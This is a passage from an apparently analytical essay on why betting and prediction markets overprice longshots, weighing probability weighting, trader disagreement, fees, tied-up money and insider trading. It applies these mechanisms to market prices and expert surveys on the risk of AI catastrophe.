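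The Polymarket prices are also a problem for the misjudgment explanation. The errors go in the direction it predicts, since contracts below 50 cents were mostly too expensive and those above 50 cents mostly too cheap. But the errors were largest in the middle of the range, where contracts were almost six percentage points too expensive around 35 cents and 7.3 points too cheap around 60 cents. Below 10 cents, the errors stayed within about half a point. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe object that theories of misjudgment make their strongest predictions at the extremes.

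That objection needs some care, because half a point is a large error relative to a price of 1 cent. A better comparison is with the curve fitted to the racetrack data, which predicts that overpricing peaks at 1.4 percentage points, at a price of about 11 cents, and almost disappears at 35 cents. Polymarket's overpricing is therefore largest where the curve predicts hardly any. Below 10 cents, Polymarket's errors also change sign from one price band to the next, which a smooth tendency to overrate small chances would not produce. Polymarket's sports contracts don't show the bias either, which is further evidence against such a tendency.

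Experience didn't remove the losses either. The least experienced fifth of accounts lost 38% on longshots, and the most experienced fifth lost 22%. If misjudgment is the cause, experienced bettors misjudge the odds too.

### Weighting a probability and believing it

Even if the compound bets support *w*(*p*), they don't show that bettors hold false beliefs. A bettor could know that a horse has a 1% chance of winning and still treat that chance as 1.6% when deciding whether to bet. Economists call this probability weighting. It has the same effect on betting odds as a false belief would, but the difference matters for a forecast, because this bettor would still answer "1%" if asked for a probability.

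Snowberg and Wolfers concede in a footnote that *w* can also describe a preference over types of gamble. The laboratory evidence behind the misjudgment explanation has the same ambiguity. The 1948 experiment that Griffith cited measured how much people would bid. In the experiments behind prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky told people the probabilities and asked them to choose between gambles, so a preference for the longshot could not come from wrong information about the odds.

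Later racetrack studies fit probability weights without assuming that bettors hold false beliefs. In *From Aggregate Betting Data to Individual Risk Preferences*, Chiappori, Salanié and colleagues (2019) studied more than 25,000 American races with a model in which bettors use the true probabilities but may weight them. Models with a utility curve and no weighting fitted poorly, even when bettors could differ in their taste for risk. The best models relied mainly on weighting. Charpin also found that models with weighting did better on French bets from 2013 to 2015. The evidence from other sports is less clear. Using over 1.6 million bookmaker odds on soccer and tennis, Reichenbach and colleagues found that models with a taste for lopsided payoffs and no explicit weighting predicted about as well as prospect theory.

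Moskowitz and Vasudevan (2020), in *What Can Betting Markets Tell Us About Investor Preferences and Beliefs*, tried to test beliefs directly using 36,609 American football and basketball games on which people could bet in two ways. A moneyline bet is on which team wins, so a bet on the weaker team pays more. In a spread bet, the bookmaker gives the weaker team a head start in points, chosen so that each side has about an even chance and the same payoff. Both bets depend on the same final score, but the favorite-longshot bias appeared only in the moneyline bets. Moskowitz and Vasudevan conclude that bettors judge the likely score correctly and that the bias comes mainly from a liking for lottery-like payoffs.

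The finding rules out a general tendency to overrate weak teams, which would have biased the spread bets too, but it doesn't rule out misjudgment of small probabilities. Spread bets have chances near 50%, where the racetrack weighting curve is almost accurate, so the misjudgment explanation also predicts little or no bias in them. Bettors can also know the expected margin without knowing how often upsets happen. Suppose a team is expected to lose by 10 points. If results typically vary around that margin with a standard deviation of 12 points, the team wins about 20% of the time, and if the standard deviation is 14 points, it wins about 24% of the time. Bettors who believed the standard deviation was 14 when it was really 12 would overpay for the weaker team on the moneyline and still get the spread right.

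Moskowitz and Vasudevan prefer a form of prospect theory that includes probability weighting. They agree with Snowberg and Wolfers that bettors give small chances too much weight in their decisions, but disagree with them about whether this reflects a mistake.

Some theories do involve a mistaken belief. The statistician Robert Henery proposed in 1985 that bettors explain away a fixed share of their losses, perhaps by blaming unusual conditions, and so underestimate how often horses lose. Jullien and Salanié report that he estimated this share at about 2.5%. Taken literally, this means bettors give a horse with no chance of winning a 2.5% chance, an error far larger than the probability of a very rare event. But Jullien and Salanié found that Henery's formula needed an extra constant to fit their own data. The mechanism also requires a history of lost bets to explain away, which nobody has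 for AI catastrophe.

### Prices and unpaid forecasts of AI catastrophe

Suppose an AI catastrophe has a 0.5% chance of happening by some date, and traders in a contract on it behave like racetrack bettors. The utility curve fitted to the racetrack data would then imply a price of about 1.1 cents, and the weighting curve about 0.9 cents. Nobody could tell from the price which explanation was right. But if we asked the same traders for a forecast with no money at stake, those who like long odds would say 0.5%, and so would those who overweight small chances only when they bet. Only traders who misjudge the probability would say 0.9%.

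A taste for risk can therefore make a market price too high without affecting an expert survey. This taste may persist without real money, since a trader on a site such as Manifold can still enjoy winning points at 50 to 1. It may be weaker in a market on AI than at the racetrack. Jullien and Salanié point out that racegoers are probably more risk-loving than most people, so racetrack estimates set an upper limit on the average person's appetite for risk.

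Probability weighting without false belief also affects only prices, and it can act on either side of the contract. Someone who buys No on an AI catastrophe at 99 cents has a small chance of losing that money. If the buyer overweights that chance, as Jullien and Salanié's estimates for favorites suggest, they will want to pay less. Because a Yes and a No contract together pay exactly one dollar, a lower price for No means a higher price for Yes. The Yes price can then overstate the risk even if nobody in the market enjoys gambling on a disaster.

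Of these causes, only misjudgment would also affect surveys and tournaments. Betting data can't show whether it does, since that takes evidence from people who state probabilities without betting on them. Racetrack data do suggest how large the effect might be. If the whole weighting curve reflected mistaken beliefs and applied unchanged to forecasts of AI extinction, the median superforecaster's 0.38% in the 2022 tournament would fall to about 0.17% after correction, and the median AI expert's 3% to about 2.1%. The correction would widen the gap between the groups from a factor of 8 to a factor of 12, so a shared tendency to overrate small chances can't explain why they disagree.

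These corrections are only illustrations, because the racetrack data stop at about 0.5%, above the superforecasters' figure, and the same curve performs poorly on Polymarket. The compound bets suggest that the size of the error also depends on how people reach their estimate. On the racetrack curve, someone who judges a 1% chance directly treats it as 1.6%, but someone who reaches it through two steps of 10% each gets 1.3%. A 0.1% chance becomes 0.24% when judged directly and 0.15% when reached through three steps of 10%. If AI forecasters make the same kind of error, those who break a catastrophe into stages should overstate its probability less than those who judge it all at once, provided they judge each stage at least as accurately as bettors judge a horse's chances.

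## Disagreement, trading costs and money tied up

A market can overprice a longshot even if its traders have no taste for risk and no shared tendency to overrate small chances. If they disagree, a minority with a high estimate can hold the price well above the average belief. Trading costs can then keep the price high, because they make betting against an unlikely event unprofitable.

### How a minority can set the price

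Suppose traders have $100 in total to bet on an event. Skeptics, who think its chance is 0.1%, hold $90, and believers, who think it is 20%, hold $10. As in Manski's model, all of them care only about expected winnings and bet everything on whichever side they think is underpriced.

The average belief, weighted by money, is 2.1%. At 2.1 cents, the believers would want about 480 Yes contracts, but the skeptics could afford only about 92 No contracts at 97.9 cents each. Every Yes contract must be paired with a No contract, so the price rises to 10 cents, where the believers' $10 buys 100 Yes contracts and the skeptics' $90 buys 100 No contracts. If the average belief is correct, the market overprices the event by a factor of almost five.

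The price equals the share of the money held by traders who think the event is more likely than the price implies. This is Manski's condition, but counting dollars instead of people. If these traders are a tenth of the total but each brings twice as much money as the others, they hold 18% of the money and the price is 18 cents.

The price would be 10 cents whether the believers put the chance at 11% or 99%, although the average belief would be 1.2% in the first case and 10% in the second. The price would fall with the believers' estimate only if that estimate dropped below 10%, because they won't pay more than they think a contract is worth.

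Traders who learn from the market price don't necessarily correct it either. Manski showed that the price stays the same when traders revise their beliefs toward it, as long as nobody changes sides. If everyone in the example moves halfway to 10%, the skeptics end up at about 5% and the believers at 15%, and the price is still 10 cents. But the average belief has risen from 2.1% to 6%, so a survey taken afterward would make the price look more reasonable than it was.

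Mukhtar Ali derived the same condition for two-horse races in 1977 and suggested that it might explain the favorite-longshot bias. At any price below 50 cents, most of the money belongs to people who think the event is less likely than the price implies. If they are right, the longshot is overpriced.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2009), in *Aggregation of Information and Beliefs*, showed that when traders start from different beliefs and can stake only limited amounts, the price moves less than new evidence warrants. The shortfall grows as traders disagree more.

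For example, suppose that starting beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, which gives a price of 50 cents. Evidence then arrives that should move a person from 50% to 1%, and everyone updates correctly. The average belief falls to 3.7%, but the price falls only to 9.1 cents, where a trader who started at 91% is indifferent between buying Yes and No. The price stays above the average belief because the same money buys more Yes contracts as they get cheaper, so fewer believers are needed to match the skeptics.

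### Cautious traders

These results depend on people staking all their money. If they instead have logarithmic utility, as Wolfers and Zitzewitz assumed in their reply to Manski, the believers in the first example stake only 18% of their money, and the price equals the money-weighted average belief of 2.1%.

In *Prediction Market Bias under Risk Aversion and Heterogeneous Beliefs*, He and Treich (2017) proved that when traders are equally wealthy and equally cautious, logarithmic utility is the only kind that makes the price equal the average belief however beliefs are distributed. When beliefs are spread symmetrically around their average, traders overprice longshots if they are less cautious than logarithmic utility implies, and underprice them if they are more cautious.

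Economists often measure caution by a number γ, which is zero for people indifferent to risk and one for people with logarithmic utility. The example's beliefs are not symmetric, but the price changes in the same direction:

| Caution (γ) | Price | Share of their money that believers stake |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 100% |
| 1/3 | 7.2% | 70% |
| 1 | 2.1% | 18% |
| 3 | 0.35% | 1.1% |

The same beliefs can therefore produce a price almost five times the average belief or one-sixth of it. In the last row, the believers stop buying after a very small stake, and the skeptics, who together have much more money, push the price down.

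Wolfers and Zitzewitz call Manski's assumptions a worst case. They compared prices with stated beliefs to see which row of such a table is realistic. Their main data came from a free contest, run over four seasons of American football, in which about 1,320 players per game estimated each team's chance of winning. Prices on weak teams were, if anything, lower than the players' average estimate, as they would be with γ at about 5. In a second comparison, between a consumer survey about the stock market and option prices, a γ of 1 or 2 fit best. Disagreement did not seem to raise the price of the less likely outcome in either comparison.

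This is useful evidence against Manski's version, but it comes mostly from moderate probabilities. The contest players also may not have been the people who set the prices, and the researchers dropped the roughly 40% of players who often answered zero or 100%.

Small bettors may also behave more like Manski's traders than their general caution suggests. The median transaction on Kalshi was $35, and Bürgi and colleagues think people are very unlikely to choose such amounts through the careful budgeting that logarithmic utility implies. Someone who sets aside $35 for a bet and spends it all acts like a risk-neutral trader with a $35 budget, even if they are cautious with their savings.

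### Fitting disagreement to market data

Gandhi and Serrano-Padial (2015) found in *Does Belief Heterogeneity Explain Asset Prices* that disagreement alone could account for the bias in betting data. In their best-fitting model, 70% of traders have almost exactly correct beliefs and the rest have widely scattered ones. They also report that the model fits better than existing explanations based on bettors' preferences.

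A racetrack betting pool shows how a minority of this size could matter. If bettors with scattered opinions place 30% of the money, spread evenly over ten horses, each horse gets at least 3% of the pool, including one with a 1% chance of winning. The well-informed majority can't bet against that horse directly and can only back the others, so its share of the pool stays at least three times its chance of winning.

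Bürgi and colleagues reached a different conclusion for Kalshi, where traders can bet against any outcome. Their model divides traders into makers, who post an offer and wait, and takers, who accept an offer already posted. A trader with a strong opinion becomes a taker, because waiting risks missing a bet that looks very profitable. Traders with milder opinions post offers at prices better for themselves, and some whose opinions are near the middle post offers on both sides.

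If beliefs are correct on average, makers in this model profit at the expense of takers, most of all when the maker's contract is cheap. Suppose a taker pays 95 cents for a contract worth 92. The maker pays 5 cents for the opposite contract, which is worth 8, a gain of 60%. In the real data, however, makers lost money on cheap contracts, and no version of the model with correct average beliefs fitted well.

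The researchers therefore added a shared error, which moves the average belief from the true probability *p* to *p* + β(0.5 − *p*). The best fits had β between 0.06 and 0.12, and the researchers chose 0.09. At that value, traders on average put a 15% chance at about 18%. Individual beliefs vary around this average with a standard deviation of 10.7 percentage points. A fairly small shared error, combined with disagreement and fees, was enough to reproduce the large losses on cheap contracts.

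This is weaker evidence against Manski's mechanism than it appears, because the calibrated model has every trader buy one contract of a standard size instead of spending a fixed number of dollars. That removes believers' advantage of being able to buy many cheap contracts with the same money. If everyone in the 90-to-10 example bought a single contract, the believers could match only a ninth of the skeptics, and the price would fall to 0.1%.

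The fitted error also provides little information about very rare events. With β at 0.09, traders would on average give a 0.1% event a probability of 4.6%, and about a third of them would give it a negative probability. The researchers fitted the model to average returns in price bands about ten cents wide, so the fit doesn't test the model at 0.1%.

### Fees, spreads and price steps

In the period Bürgi and colleagues studied, which ended in April 2025, Kalshi charged takers 0.07*P*(1 − *P*) dollars per contract at a price of *P* dollars, rounding the total up to the next cent. It charged makers nothing then but has since begun to charge them too. Rounding raised the fee on a single 1-cent contract to 1 cent, which doubled the buyer's cost. On 100 such contracts the fee was 7 cents, or 7% of the stake.

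The same fee formula applied to the trader on the other side. A taker who bought 100 No contracts at 99 cents also paid a 7-cent fee, which was a tiny part of the $99 stake but 7% of the $1 they could win. Still, fees alone can't sustain a large pricing error. If an event has a 0.1% chance and rounding is negligible, a taker who knows this can profit on average by buying Yes below about 0.093 cents, or by buying No when the Yes price is above about 0.108 cents.

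The gap between buying and selling prices is usually a larger cost. Six days before the release of US inflation figures for April 2025, Kalshi traders could immediately buy a contract on inflation above 0.3% for 32 cents, or bet against it for 72 cents. The two together cost $1.04 and paid $1. A trader who bought Yes at 32 cents could have resold it at once for only 28 cents, the highest posted bid.

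Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that Polymarket buyers who accepted a seller's price lost 31% on the average longshot contract, while those who posted their own offers lost 3.5%. But per dollar spent, the losses were 22% and 18%. Accepting the seller's price therefore explains much of the loss on a typical contract but little of the money longshot buyers lost overall.

Some of these buyers may have planned to sell their contracts before the markets resolved. The researchers tracked $64.6 million of longshot purchases made through posted offers. Over the next day, the contracts traded at 5% to 7% more than the buyers had paid, but by the time the markets resolved, the purchases had lost 36%. A trader could knowingly buy an overpriced longshot hoping to resell it quickly, although the later trades may have been at sellers' prices that the original buyer could not have obtained.

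Kalshi's minimum price of 1 cent was ten times too high for an event with a 0.1% probability, but a taker who bought No at 99 cents could expect to gain only about 0.8 cents after the fee, a return of 0.84%. Whether that return is worthwhile depends on how long the money is tied up.

### Interest on the stake

Money in a savings account at 4% interest earns 0.84% in about 11 weeks. If the contract has longer than that to run and the exchange pays no interest, a trader who is sure the price is ten times too high would expect to earn more by leaving the money in the bank.

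Let *p* be the probability of an event, π the price, *r* the annual interest rate and *T* the number of years until the contract pays. Someone who buys Yes gives up π(1 + *r*)^*T* dollars at the end in return for an expected payout of *p*, so the purchase is worthwhile only if

π < *p*/(1 + *r*)^*T*.

A No contract costs 1 − π and has an expected payout of 1 − *p*, so buying No is worthwhile only if

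π > 1 − (1 − *p*)/(1 + *r*)^*T*.

At any price between these two, a trader who knows the true probability can't gain by buying either side and holding to the end. For an event with a 0.1% chance, one year away, at 4% interest, the range runs from about 0.1% to 3.9%. The lower limit is close to the true probability because a Yes buyer ties up only a fraction of a cent, while the upper limit is 39 times the true probability because a No buyer ties up almost a dollar.

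The range widens quickly with time. If *q* is the Yes buyer's belief and *q*′ is the No buyer's, adding the two conditions shows that both can expect to gain only if *q* − *q*′ is more than (1 + *r*)^*T* − 1. The last column gives this minimum disagreement, again at 4% interest:

| Time until payment | Buy Yes only below | Buy No only above | Disagreement needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 0.10% | 0.21% | 0.1 points |
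| 1 year | 0.096% | 3.9% | 4 points |
| 5 years | 0.082% | 17.9% | 22 points |
| 10 years | 0.068% | 32.5% | 48 points |

Money in the bank doubles in about 17.7 years. If a contract pays only at its deadline, and the deadline is at least that far away, two people could not both expect to gain more from it than from the bank, even if one were certain that the event will happen and the other were certain that it won't.

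One year before the deadline, someone who is certain that an event won't happen still has no reason to buy No when Yes trades at 3%, because the 3.1% return is less than the bank pays. Skeptics may therefore be staying out of the market, so a price of 3% doesn't show that they think the chance is anywhere near 3%.

Trading costs alone don't push a price to the top of the range. If everyone believes the chance is 0.1%, no two traders can both expect to gain, and the market may show only an old trade or a wide gap between buy and sell offers. A skeptic who believes the chance is 0.1% will sell a one-year contract only if somebody else believes it is above about 4.1%. The trades that happen therefore reflect the highest beliefs more than typical ones.

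Kalshi and Polymarket have started offering interest on open positions, which shrinks the range. If a trader can earn 4% elsewhere and the exchange pays 3.5% on the stake, the upper limit for the one-year contract falls from 3.9% to about 0.6%. But over ten years, a gap of half a percentage point a year would allow a price of about 5% for an event with a 0.1% chance.

### Tests of the cost explanation

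Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, used more than 500,000 transactions in 1,787 markets to test how the time left affects calibration. Their model predicts that longshots are more overpriced, and favorites more underpriced, when the deadline is further away. As predicted, prices were reasonably well calibrated when little time remained but significantly biased for events further in the future. Le's slopes for sports contracts on Kalshi also rose with the time left, although those for entertainment contracts did not.

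However, unpaid interest can't explain the bias in Kalshi's short-dated prices. Over ten days at 4%, it costs a No buyer about a tenth of a cent per dollar, whereas the line fitted by Bürgi and colleagues implies that a 5-cent contract is overpriced by about 1.6 cents. The bias was also about as strong in the last trade before the market closed (a slope of 0.036) as it was ten days earlier (0.038). If unpaid interest were the main cause, the bias should have almost disappeared by the end.

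The Polymarket evidence also counts against a simple cost explanation. Cheap contracts lost money even where the records report no trading fee. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe compared markets by their fees and by whether traders could share collateral, which means using one deposit to back several bets:

| Longshots in | Return per contract | Return per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Markets with no reported fee | −5.2% | −20.8% |
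| Markets with a reported fee | −13.0% | +10.0% |
| Events without shared collateral | −5.9% | −9.8% |
| Events with shared collateral | −7.8% | −25.8% |

The per-dollar interval for markets without fees includes zero, so the loss there is clearer when each contract counts equally.

Shared collateral is closer to a test of the tied-up-money explanation. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win an election. Normally, a trader who wants to create Yes contracts on all three has to deposit three dollars, one for each pair of Yes and No contracts. With shared collateral, one dollar is enough, because only one of the three Yes contracts can pay. Selling overpriced longshots then ties up less money, so losses on longshots should be smaller, but they were larger by both measures.

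The study compares different events, and those with shared collateral may attract more wishful betting. The researchers also know only whether traders could share collateral, not how much cash each trader committed. The results don't separate contracts lasting a week from those lasting years, even though the price range in which nobody gains by trading is more than 100 times wider at ten years than at ten days. The results show that longshots can be overpriced without large trading costs, but not that such costs are unimportant for distant deadlines.

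Longshots in the quarter of cases with the most previous trading lost 29% per dollar, compared with 4% in the quarter with the least. More trading should narrow the gap between buying and selling prices, so if that gap were the main cause of the losses, longshots with the most previous trading should have lost less.

### Contracts on AI catastrophe

Forecasters disagree widely about AI catastrophe, and the questions have distant deadlines. Suppose that superforecasters and AI experts traded a contract paying $1 if AI caused human extinction by 2100, and that each group held its median belief from the 2022 tournament, 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for experts. Suppose also that a winning contract was certain to pay out, trading was free, and both groups staked all their money, as Manski's traders do. The experts would need only 3% of the money to hold the price at 3 cents, even though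 the average belief, weighted by money, would be 0.46%. If the traders had logarithmic utility instead, the price would match that average, at 0.46 cents.

It's hard to say which case is closer to a real market on AI. Most of the evidence for cautious trading comes from football and the stock market, where few beliefs are near zero. Wolfers and Zitzewitz themselves warn that prices close to $0 may be less reliable when beliefs are very dispersed, when something restricts trading, or when traders are unusually willing to take risks. At least the first two are likely for a contract on AI catastrophe. If traders are very cautious, though, disagreement could push the price below the average belief.

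Over such a long period, the two groups might not trade at all if money tied up in a contract earns no interest. With 74 years to go and 4% interest available elsewhere, the experts would pay at most 0.16 cents for a contract that they think has a 3% chance of paying a dollar. The superforecasters would bet against it only at a Yes price above 94.5 cents. The midpoint between those offers would be 47 cents, which is far from either group's estimate.

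Manifold uses play money, so bettors don't forgo interest on real money, but they can't use what they've tied up in one bet on other questions. Someone who bet No when its market gave a 14% chance of AI wiping out humanity before 2100, and held to the end, would gain about 16% over 74 years, or 0.2% a year. In March 2025, another market gave a 5% chance of AI killing more than 5% of humanity before 2030. A successful No bet made then and held through 2029 would earn about 1.1% a year. A skeptic who finds either price absurd can easily find a better use for the play money, unless they expect other bettors to lower the price soon.

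The cost of waiting is much smaller for AI contracts with nearer deadlines, such as those on which company will have the best model. The closest category in the Polymarket data is technology, where Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that longshots lost 21% on the average contract and 19% per dollar, although the interval for the per-dollar figure includes zero. These losses may reflect disagreement or misjudgment, but the results can't be applied to a contract lasting decades because the cost of waiting would be much larger.

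Surveys and tournaments avoid these problems, since nobody has to find a trading partner or lock up a stake. The objection on Marginal Revolution was that Manski had not shown any other way of combining opinions to be more accurate than a market. Manski did suggest asking people for their probabilities directly and, if necessary, paying them under a proper scoring rule, which gives them the highest expected payment when they report their true beliefs. Asking directly would also show how widely opinions vary, which a single price can't do. In the tournament example, the price would be 3 cents whether the more worried group held 3% of the money or all of it.

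If these mechanisms inflate AI prices, a market's price should be higher than the average probability its own traders give the event. Researchers could test this by asking the traders in one market for their probabilities and comparing the average with the price on the same day. Comparing Manifold with the 2022 tournament doesn't work as a test, because different people answered different questions.

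## Traders with inside information

Some bettors know more than others, and their effect on longshot prices depends on who sets those prices. A bookmaker who fears insiders charges more for bets on longshots, which makes unlikely outcomes look likelier than they are. On an open exchange, insiders can buy cheap contracts before the price rises, and those contracts then win more often than their prices imply.

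### A bookmaker who fears insiders

*Prices of State Contingent Claims with Insider Traders, and the Favourite-Longshot Bias* (Shin, 1992) models a horse race in which a share *z* of the money comes from insiders who already know the winner. Each of the other bettors is sure that a particular horse will win, and the fraction of them backing each horse equals its true chance of winning, *p*. The bookmaker knows every horse's chance but can't tell which customers are insiders, and competition reduces the bookmaker's average profit to zero.

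When a horse wins, the bookmaker has to pay the insiders who backed it as well as its ordinary backers. Suppose insiders place 2% of the money bet. If a horse with a 50% chance wins, their bets raise the share of money on the winner from 50% to 51%. If a horse with a 0.1% chance wins, their bets raise that share from 0.1% to about 2.1%, and the bookmaker pays all of the winning bets at very long odds. The bookmaker therefore shortens the odds on longshots most.

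The price of a $1 payout on horse *i* works out as

π*ᵢ* = *S* × √(*zpᵢ* + (1 − *z*)*pᵢ*²),

where *S* is the sum of the square roots for all the horses. With no insiders, every price equals the true chance. Now take a race in which one horse has a 0.1% chance, two others have 49.95% each, and *z* is 2%. The longshot's price is 0.46%, more than four times its true chance, while each favorite costs 51.1%, about 2% too much.

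The relative error grows as the event gets rarer. When *p* is far below *z*, the price is roughly √(*zp*), so halving the true chance cuts the price by only about 30%. A horse with a 0.01% chance would be priced at about 0.14%, fourteen times its true chance. But the formula fails for a yes-or-no bet on such an unlikely event, because it gives the near-certain side a price slightly above $1.

### Doubts about Shin's model

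The economist Karl Whelan objects that the ordinary bettors in Shin's model ignore the odds. Real bettors respond to them strongly. After Britain replaced its tax on bets with a tax on bookmakers' profits in 2001, betting away from the tracks doubled within a year.

In *How Does Inside Information Affect Sports Betting Odds?* (2023), Whelan prefers the model from Shin's *Optimal Betting Odds against Insider Traders* (1991). In that model, two teams play, and ordinary bettors compare the odds with their own beliefs. Shin found that the bookmaker should set the ratio of the two prices equal to the square root of the ratio of the teams' chances. If the chances are 70% and 30%, a bet on the favorite should cost about 1.5 times as much as a bet on the longshot, even though the favorite is about 2.3 times as likely to win.

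Economists often attribute this rule to insiders, but Whelan points out that the insiders' share of the money doesn't appear in it. The bias comes from disagreement among the other bettors. Suppose their beliefs about the favorite's chance of winning are spread evenly between 60% and 80%, and the true chance is 70%. At fair odds, half of the bettors back each team. If the bookmaker cuts the payout on both teams by 10%, only 11% still want to bet on the favorite, but 33% still want to bet on the longshot. A bookmaker with little competition can therefore charge more for longshots even without insiders.

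When Whelan assumed that ordinary bettors' beliefs fall within six percentage points of the truth, insiders hardly changed the relative odds. For a favorite with a 60% chance of winning, raising the insiders' share from zero to 10% changed the ratio of the two teams' odds by less than half a percent. Bookmakers also couldn't stay in business if insiders bet more than 5% of the money, because they would lose on every match. These results are for ordinary sports matches and don't rule out a larger effect on an event with a 0.1% chance.

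Measuring the number of insiders is also difficult. *Measuring the Incidence of Insider Trading in a Market for State-Contingent Claims* (Shin, 1993) proposed estimating their share from the odds, and later researchers have applied this method to many sports. For soccer and tennis, it gives estimates of 3% to 6%. But *On Estimates of Insider Trading in Sports Betting* (Whelan, 2024) shows that the method also gives an estimate of 5% for an even match with no insiders if the two prices add up to 105%. The method assumes that bookmakers make no profit, so it counts their margin as money lost to insiders. *The Favourite‐Longshot Bias, Bookmaker Margins and Insider Trading* (Cain, Law and Peel, 2003) found that margins rise with the number of competitors, as Shin's model predicts. The same problem weakens this evidence, because margins can also vary with bookmakers' costs and the competition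 between them.

A different model of competing bookmakers gives a much smaller bias for rare events. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2005), in *Parimutuel versus Fixed-Odds Markets*, assume that insiders have useful hints but don't know the winner, and that outsiders bet the same amount on each of two horses. The price is then

π = μ*p*/(μ*p* + 1 − *p*),

where μ is above one and grows with the number of insiders. However small *p* is, the price is never more than μ times too high. In their worked example, μ = √(1 + *N*/*a*), where *N* is the insiders' money and *a* is the outsiders' money on each horse. If insiders have 2% of all the money, μ is about 1.02, and an event with a 0.1% chance costs 0.102%.

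With the same 2%, the price in Shin's model is 0.46%. The gap arises partly because Shin's insiders know the winner, and partly because very few outsiders back his longshots. In the 2005 model, outsiders put half their money on the longshot, so insiders account for only a small part of the money bet on it. Neither model fits a contract on AI catastrophe well, because nobody knows the outcome, as Shin's insiders do, and few people would put half their money on catastrophe, as outsiders do on the longshot in the 2005 model.

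### Informed bettors in a pool

In a racetrack pool, no bookmaker sets the odds, and inside information can create the favorite-longshot bias or reverse it. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2010) explain this by comparing how much bettors know with how much their bets vary by chance. Many people bet in the last seconds before a race, so they can't learn from the final odds.

Suppose two horses look equally good to the public, and each bettor has private information that leads to a bet on the winner two times out of three. One horse ends up with exactly one more bet than the other. All the other bets cancel out, and the extra bet is twice as likely to be on the winner as on the loser. The less popular horse therefore has a one-in-three chance however many people bet, but its share of the pool depends on their number:

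| Bettors | Less popular horse's share of the pool | Its true chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 33% |
| 3 | 33% | 33% |
| 5 | 40% | 33% |
| 101 | 49.5% | 33% |

When there is only one bettor, the pool's odds give too much weight to a single opinion and underprice the longshot. They overprice it when there are five or more bettors, because they then give too little weight to the evidence. The error can be much larger when the bets are lopsided. If nine of ten bettors back one horse, the other horse has 10% of the pool but only a 0.4% chance of winning.

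Lottery players have no information about which number will win. Every number is equally likely, but people who pick a popular number share the prize if it wins, so the numbers that attract the most money return the least.

Ottaviani and Sørensen also consider races whose result can't be determined even from all the bettors' information combined, perhaps because of the weather. If two-thirds of the bettors in a very large pool back the horse that the evidence favors, the other horse gets 33% of the money. But if the evidence points to the real winner only 60% of the time, the other horse wins 40% of races, so it is underpriced. Information about AI catastrophe is likely to be incomplete in this way.

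But the mechanism has little direct bearing on Kalshi or Polymarket, where traders can see the current price and respond to it. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that the bias would disappear if bettors could change their bets after seeing the final odds. A laboratory experiment suggests that asking bettors to estimate probabilities can also prevent the bias. In *Information Aggregation and Beliefs in Experimental Parimutuel Betting Markets* (Koessler, Noussair and Ziegelmeyer, 2007), groups of eight people with different information bet in turn. The favorite-longshot bias appeared when participants only placed bets, even if observers were estimating the probabilities. It did not appear when the bettors estimated the probabilities themselves, and their bets combined the group's information better.

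### Buying before the price moves

On an exchange, insiders can buy from traders who don't know that an event is about to happen. For example, suppose 100 events each have a 10% chance of happening, and contracts on them sell for 10 cents. Ordinary traders buy 1,000 contracts on each event, and ten of the events happen. Insiders know which ten, and they buy another 500 contracts on each of those before the price moves. Of the 105,000 contracts sold, 15,000 (14.3%) pay out, although the price was 10 cents and 10% of the events happened.

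The sellers lose money in this example. If they expected insiders, as Shin's bookmaker does, they would need to charge 14.3 cents to break even, assuming sales stayed the same. At that price, ordinary buyers would lose 30% on average and insiders would gain 600%, while longshot buyers as a group would break even. A researcher who looked only at the average return would find no bias, but anyone who read the price as a probability would overestimate a 10% chance as 14.3%.

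Whether longshots look too cheap or too expensive therefore depends on how well sellers anticipate insiders. There is some evidence that sellers in Polymarket's military markets charged too little. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) covers 66,425 large bets on unlikely outcomes. In each, one account spent at least $2,500 within an hour at an average price of 35 cents or less, well above the 10-cent limit in the Polymarket study of longshot returns. Overall, 14% of these bets won, but in markets on military and defense matters 52% did. If prices had been fair, no more than 35% would be expected to win.

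The 52% win rate is less decisive evidence of inside information than it looks, because a single event can settle many bets. When the United States struck Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, contracts for three different days paid out. Eight accounts had placed 19 qualifying bets on those contracts and made $1.8 million. A few surprising attacks could raise the win rate considerably even if all the buyers relied on public news.

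The nonprofit also found that winning bets outnumbered losing ones in most of the twelve hours before military markets closed. Part of this pattern is automatic, because these markets often close early when the attack happens, and any bet on an attack made just before an early close wins. The losing bets came from markets that stayed open until their deadlines.

A second report, the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (August 2026), tries to identify the accounts involved. It examines 78,496 longshot bets by 12,355 accounts and finds 152 suspicious accounts in military markets. An account counts as suspicious if it bets on only one or two types of market and wins at least 75% of its longshot bets. The group's announcement, *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security*, reports that the 152 accounts won more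 than $8 million and that suspicious accounts earned an average return of 132%, while high-volume traders had small losses.

The high return mostly follows from the definition. Anyone who wins 75% of equal-sized bets at 35 cents or less, and holds them to the end, gains at least 114%. Lucky gamblers who place only a few bets can also meet the standard. The timing is more informative, since more than half of the suspicious accounts made their first longshot bet within two days of joining Polymarket. In the markets around the strikes on Iran, high-volume traders and bots then bought the same contracts. Such copying moves the inside information into the price, but only after the insiders have bought cheaply.

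*Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) cites a study by Gómez-Cram and colleagues that flagged 1,950 of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts, about one in 900, as possible insiders. Suspected insiders haven't made longshots profitable in political markets as a whole.

Insider trading also doesn't guarantee an accurate market. In the *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026), which covers 1.2 billion trades, markets with more signs of informed trading had larger forecasting errors. The informed traders may not have caused the errors, since an event that surprises the public is both hard to forecast and profitable for insiders.

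### Criminal charges

In April 2026, US prosecutors charged an Army master sergeant with making about $410,000 on Polymarket by using classified information about an American operation in Venezuela. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) describes this as the first federal indictment for insider trading on a prediction market.

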